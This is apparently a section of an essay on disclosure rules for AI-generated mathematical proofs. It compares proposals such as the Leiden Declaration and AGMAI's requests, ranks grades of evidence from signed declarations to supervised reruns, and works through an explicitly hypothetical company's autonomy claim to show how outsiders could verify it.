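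## Disclosure rules proposed so far, and a record that outsiders could check

A missing log is stronger evidence against a laboratory that had agreed to keep one. No AI company is known to have agreed to keep logs of its mathematical work, and nobody can force one to. Since June 2026, several groups of mathematicians have set out what they think authors and companies should disclose. Most ask authors to declare how they used AI, but few ask for evidence that a suspicious reader could test.

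### What the proposals require

The most widely signed proposal is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reported more than 130 signatories on the day it appeared, 2 June 2026, and the declaration's website later listed 2,616. Authors who follow it add a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section to their papers, which covers language models, proof assistants and other software. If they cannot trace an idea to its source, they say so in the paper. They choose the precise form of the section and don't have to include prompts or failed attempts. An author who used a model for the decisive lemma could therefore write the same sentence as one who used it only to tidy the English.

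Publishers' rules from 2023 are similar. That year arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post their preprints, told authors to report significant use of text-generating AI and not to list a model as an author. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, took the same position on authorship and asked authors to state which tool they used and how.

Such declarations often leave out how people used AI. Tian and Narayanan could not tell this for 11 of the 24 results they classified. These were the eight mentioned earlier and three more, two of which came from OpenAI. The declarations for nine of the 11 named the model or product, but that did not show how people had used it. By contrast, Vincent Tan wrote in two papers that he had independently verified every statement and proof. Another author, Papailiopoulos, admitted that he did not fully understand the proof his agents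 had produced, so Tian and Narayanan classed its reasoning as unchecked.

The word "autonomous" needs the same care in other fields. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate scientific research, flags levels of autonomy that developers claimed but nobody outside checked. Of the 24 runnable systems in the survey, 21 had at least one disclosed point where a person could step in.

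Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October to discuss how their profession should adapt to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests that larger groups could list who did the investigation, analysis, validation and writing, as the laboratory sciences do. If a paper doesn't separate these roles, all its authors should understand it in detail and take responsibility for its claims, even if Lean has accepted the proof. Readers could see from a list of roles who claims to have found the idea, but they would still have to trust the authors that the claim is true.

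Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose "human-AI interaction cards" to document how people and a model worked together, and they have published full transcripts of their prompts and the model's outputs. When a solution turned out to be in the literature already, they also searched the model's reasoning logs to check that it had not simply copied the solution. They accept that the model could still have absorbed it in training, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

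A card for one paper can be accurate and still mislead readers about the model. DeepMind's eigenweights paper, for example, grew out of tests on many research problems, and the model made no progress by itself on most of them. Feng and colleagues report this, but a card that covered only the eigenweights paper would not need to include it.

AGMAI, the advisory group of nine mathematicians, makes the most detailed request to companies. It consulted the mathematical community and received more than 600 replies. For each result, AGMAI wants the laboratory to publish:

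- the name of the model and the prompts
- a chain of thought, which the laboratory may summarize
- the time taken and the estimated cost
- an account of how the laboratory came to use AI on that problem

Companies should also deposit the papers in a repository that no AI laboratory controls and that records later changes.

These requests have a large gap, because they apply only to results that nobody yet understands. If a responsible mathematician fully understands a paper, AGMAI asks only for the usual preprint, peer review and talks. A laboratory could therefore have an employee study a proof until he understood it, and then publish it without the prompts. The gap is probably unintended. The employee's understanding helps readers trust and use the proof, but it doesn't show them how the model found it.

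OpenAI's October release met only some of AGMAI's requests, and the company put the papers in its own repository.

Peter Woit's *A Modest Proposal* goes further than AGMAI in asking about training data. The European Mathematical Society proposed no rule after the Navier–Stokes announcement and left questions of authorship and credit for later. Terence Tao set up a community wiki that tracks progress made with AI on the Erdős problems. It can help people correct a claim that a result is new, but it doesn't give them access to anyone's prompts.

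| Proposal | Declaration or evidence? | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | Declaration | Journals and societies that adopt it |
| arXiv and journal rules of 2023 | Declaration | Moderators and editors, for papers sent to them |
| Harvard CMSA | Declaration | Departments, when they hire and promote |
| Tian and Narayanan | Declaration for each stage of the work | Journals, if they adopt it |
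| Feng and colleagues | Evidence selected by the laboratory | The laboratory itself |
| AGMAI | Evidence, with summaries allowed | Nobody, since companies can ignore it |
| *A Modest Proposal* | Evidence | Nobody, except through public pressure |

### The demand to stop using inaccessible models

AGMAI would prefer that much of this evidence were unnecessary. It opens its statement by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other researchers cannot use. Capucci (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, welcomed the demand. According to his summary of a later part of the statement, the practice seriously harms mathematicians, and companies would help more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to the strongest models. The European Mathematical Society had also called the lack of access to OpenAI's model "a major problem".

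If companies complied, outsiders could rerun an announced result at public prices and without anyone's permission, though they would still not know its history. Compliance would also burden the companies, which need to find out what a new model can do before they release it, and hard open problems are a useful test. If a model solved one, keeping the proof secret until release would leave other people working on a solved problem.

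A milder rule might be easier to accept. It would let companies test their models on any problem and publish any proof, but bar them from claiming that a model had worked alone until outsiders could run it or inspect the log.

### Five grades of evidence

A reader should be able to see at a glance whether a laboratory has only signed an autonomy claim or has let outsiders test it. The table lists five grades of evidence. The costs are rough estimates for a run that used $40,000 of computing, like the hypothetical run described below.

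| Grade | Cost | What it supports | False claims it would still let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed declaration:** a named person states what people did, when, and how many attempts the model made | An hour of work | Little by itself, but somebody is answerable for it | Anything the signer is willing to assert or wrongly believes |
| **Published inputs and counts:** the laboratory prints every human message, its standing instructions to the model, and the number of runs and problems | About a day, if the software labels messages by origin | The listed messages contain no hint; the model succeeded at the stated rate in the listed runs | "No hints", when staff left a prompt off the list; "three of 40", when they left out failed runs |
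| **Committed log:** the laboratory publishes dated fingerprints of the full log during the work | A few weeks of engineering once, then very little | The record existed by the stated times, and nobody changed it later | "The model wrote this lemma", when someone mislabelled it at the time; "work began on 1 March", when there were earlier runs |
| **Confidential inspection:** outsiders read the log and computing records, and question staff | About $23,000 | Staff typed no unlisted hint into the recorded systems; the run count is right | "Nobody helped", when an employee acted on a rumour and never mentioned it; "no borrowed ideas", when the model learned a reworded draft |
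| **Supervised rerun:** outsiders watch the same snapshot start again from the bare statement | About $4,000 | The model can find the proof without help | "It had no help the first time" |

Three inspectors would cost $150,000 for three months, so the $23,000 would pay them for two weeks. The rerun is cheaper than the inspection for this run, but a rerun for the Navier–Stokes proof would cost millions of dollars, much more than an inspection.

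Reports should list every check that outsiders made, since naming only the highest grade would hide a missing inspection.

Confidential inspection has a recent precedent in AI safety. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication. An inquiry into a proof would need nearly all the same arrangements, although the pilot does not cover mathematics. If OpenAI can agree on them for safety research, it would be hard to argue that they are impossible for a theorem.

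### An invented proof, checked line by line

Suppose an imaginary company, Larkfield, announces on 15 March 2027 that its unreleased model has proved a conjecture about graph colouring. It claims that the model succeeded in three of 40 attempts, "with no human input after launch". Larkfield had chosen ten open problems in advance and run the model 40 times on each. Each run used 2 million tokens at $50 per million, so a run cost $100 and all 400 cost $40,000.

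| Line of the record | Larkfield's entry | How an outsider would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A Lean file that uses only the three standard axioms | Compile it, print the axioms and read the definitions |
| Registration | 1 March, 08:40: fingerprint of the ten problems, prompts, harness and settings, dated by two authorities | Recompute the fingerprint from the released files and verify both signatures |
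| Snapshot | Training ended on 12 February; fingerprint of the weights | Ask the inspectors, who compare it with the stored weights and read the training records |
| Log | 60,000 messages from 1 March, 09:00, to 4 March, 21:00, with 84 hourly fingerprints | Check that each fingerprint extends the previous one |
| Human inputs | 12 messages: ten opening prompts, one "continue", and one request to tidy the finished proof | Read them and check that each belongs to the fingerprinted log |
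| Attempts | 3 successes in 40 runs on the conjecture; none in 360 runs on the other nine problems | Compare the list with the registration; inspectors also compare it with the serving system's records |
| Sources | 214 stored papers that the agents opened | Ask a specialist to look for the key lemma in them |
| Edits | The raw proof and the final version, with 31 changes | Compare the two files with an ordinary text-comparison program |
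| Inspection | Three inspectors, 19–30 April | Read their report, including any request that Larkfield refused |
| Rerun | 4 May: 2 successes in 40 offline runs | Read the observers' report and confirm that the seeds came from that day's public random values |

An outsider needs less than ten kilobytes of fingerprints and hashes to run the public checks of the log. Reading the Lean definitions would probably take longer than everything else combined.

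The human inputs include the message "continue", which staff sent to run 17 after it stalled and before it found the proof. The message contains no mathematics, but the inspectors discover that four other runs on the same problem also stalled and that nobody restarted them. An employee had apparently read the partial work and judged run 17 the most promising. Larkfield therefore has to correct its announcement to say that the model succeeded twice with no human input after launch, and a third time after a person chose to restart a stalled run.

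The rerun agrees well with the corrected figure of two in 40. It could have failed by chance, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 13% chance of failing 40 times in a row. Sixty runs would have reduced that chance to just under 5% and cost another $2,000.

Suppose a rival produces a draft dated 20 February that contains the key lemma. The model can't have learned it in training, which ended on 12 February. If the draft isn't among the 214 papers either, the most likely remaining route is a person, and a specialist can read all 12 human messages in a few minutes. The harness and settings need reading too, because someone could have put a hint there before the launch.

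A draft from January would be harder to rule out, especially if the rival had typed it into Larkfield's chat product. The inspectors would have to search the training data, and they could miss a reworded version.

The log also has a gap at its start, since the snapshot existed from 12 February but the log begins on 1 March. Staff could have spent those 17 days trying different hints, then written the best one into the harness as general advice. Outsiders would see the advice in the registered files without knowing where it came from, so the inspectors should ask for the serving system's records from 12 February onwards.

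### Objections to requiring a record

Human authors never had to document their thinking. In the comments on *A Modest Proposal*, Woit replies that he thinks mathematicians need to know how AI tools produce results to decide how to deal with them. He says he isn't asking for inspiration to be repeatable.

That is a good reason to want the information, but a company's duty to supply it comes from the autonomy claim. If Larkfield had published its theorem without claiming autonomy, it would need only the citations and disclosures expected of any author.

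Once a proof has been checked, readers can accept the theorem without knowing how the proof was produced. Some disputes about credit don't need that history either. AGMAI wants companies to cite the papers that first introduced an idea, even if their model discovered it independently. Under that rule, Stephen Miller's complaint that OpenAI failed to cite his 2016 argument can be settled by comparing the two papers, without establishing whether the model had read his. Disputes about dates, human help or private drafts do need a log of how the proof was produced.

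In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) present five results in Banach space theory for which AI generated the key ideas and proofs. They worry that if committees discount such theorems and cannot detect hidden AI use, "honest disclosure may be penalized, whereas nondisclosure may be rewarded". Young researchers are most at risk because their careers may depend on a few results. Some might keep their best ideas away from AI for fear of losing the credit.

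They propose judging a theorem by its mathematical merits while still requiring authors to be open about the process. That works for a journal but less well for a hiring committee, which also wants to know what the applicant can do. Harvard CMSA partly addresses this by asking departments to give credit for other work too, such as posing good questions and turning an AI-generated proof into readable mathematics. Authors would then have less to lose by disclosing AI use, though they could still benefit from hiding it.

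Companies have the opposite temptation, to understate human help, because a proof looks more impressive when the model produced it alone. Feng and colleagues note that mathematicians can also gain publicity by overstating what AI contributed to their own work. Because people have incentives to lie in both directions, declarations alone are weak evidence, and honest people benefit when they can prove what they say.

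Reporting failures honestly can also hurt a company. Larkfield solved one problem in ten, which looks worse than a rival's single success reported without a failure count. Readers can reduce this disadvantage by treating the rival's success rate as unknown.

The Banach space project suggests that small teams could afford to keep much of a record that outsiders could check. Acuaviva and Acuaviva used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Codex rather than a specially built system. They put the original AI outputs on a website and described their changes. Four of the proofs were essentially correct and mainly needed editing, while the fifth needed reorganizing and lacked several arguments. They also published a second proof of one theorem, which they had not yet fully checked. A team that saves its prompts could easily add them to such a website.

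Inspections and supervised reruns are more expensive, but they matter most for unreleased models, because outsiders can test public ones themselves. The owners of unreleased models can usually pay. AGMAI already calls for companies to fund the work of understanding their proofs, with established nonprofit institutions distributing the money. The same arrangement could pay for inspectors.

Inspectors can examine a random sample of a large release instead of every result. If a tenth of OpenAI's October results had depended on undisclosed hints, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one that did. Each inspection should take much less than two weeks, because most of those runs were short.

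**Mathematicians have little leverage over companies.** The Leiden Declaration acknowledges that mathematicians have no role in corporate decisions comparable to their role in universities and public policy. AHM responded to the October release by urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Those who did would lose their chance to influence what OpenAI publishes.

Mathematicians have more leverage over a company's reputation. OpenAI asked outside experts to check its unit-distance proof and approached mathematicians about an advisory board, presumably because it valued their judgement. Experts could refuse to write a companion paper or give a supportive quote until the company publishes its prompts and the number of attempts it made. OpenAI entered First Proof even though it already sets conditions of this kind.
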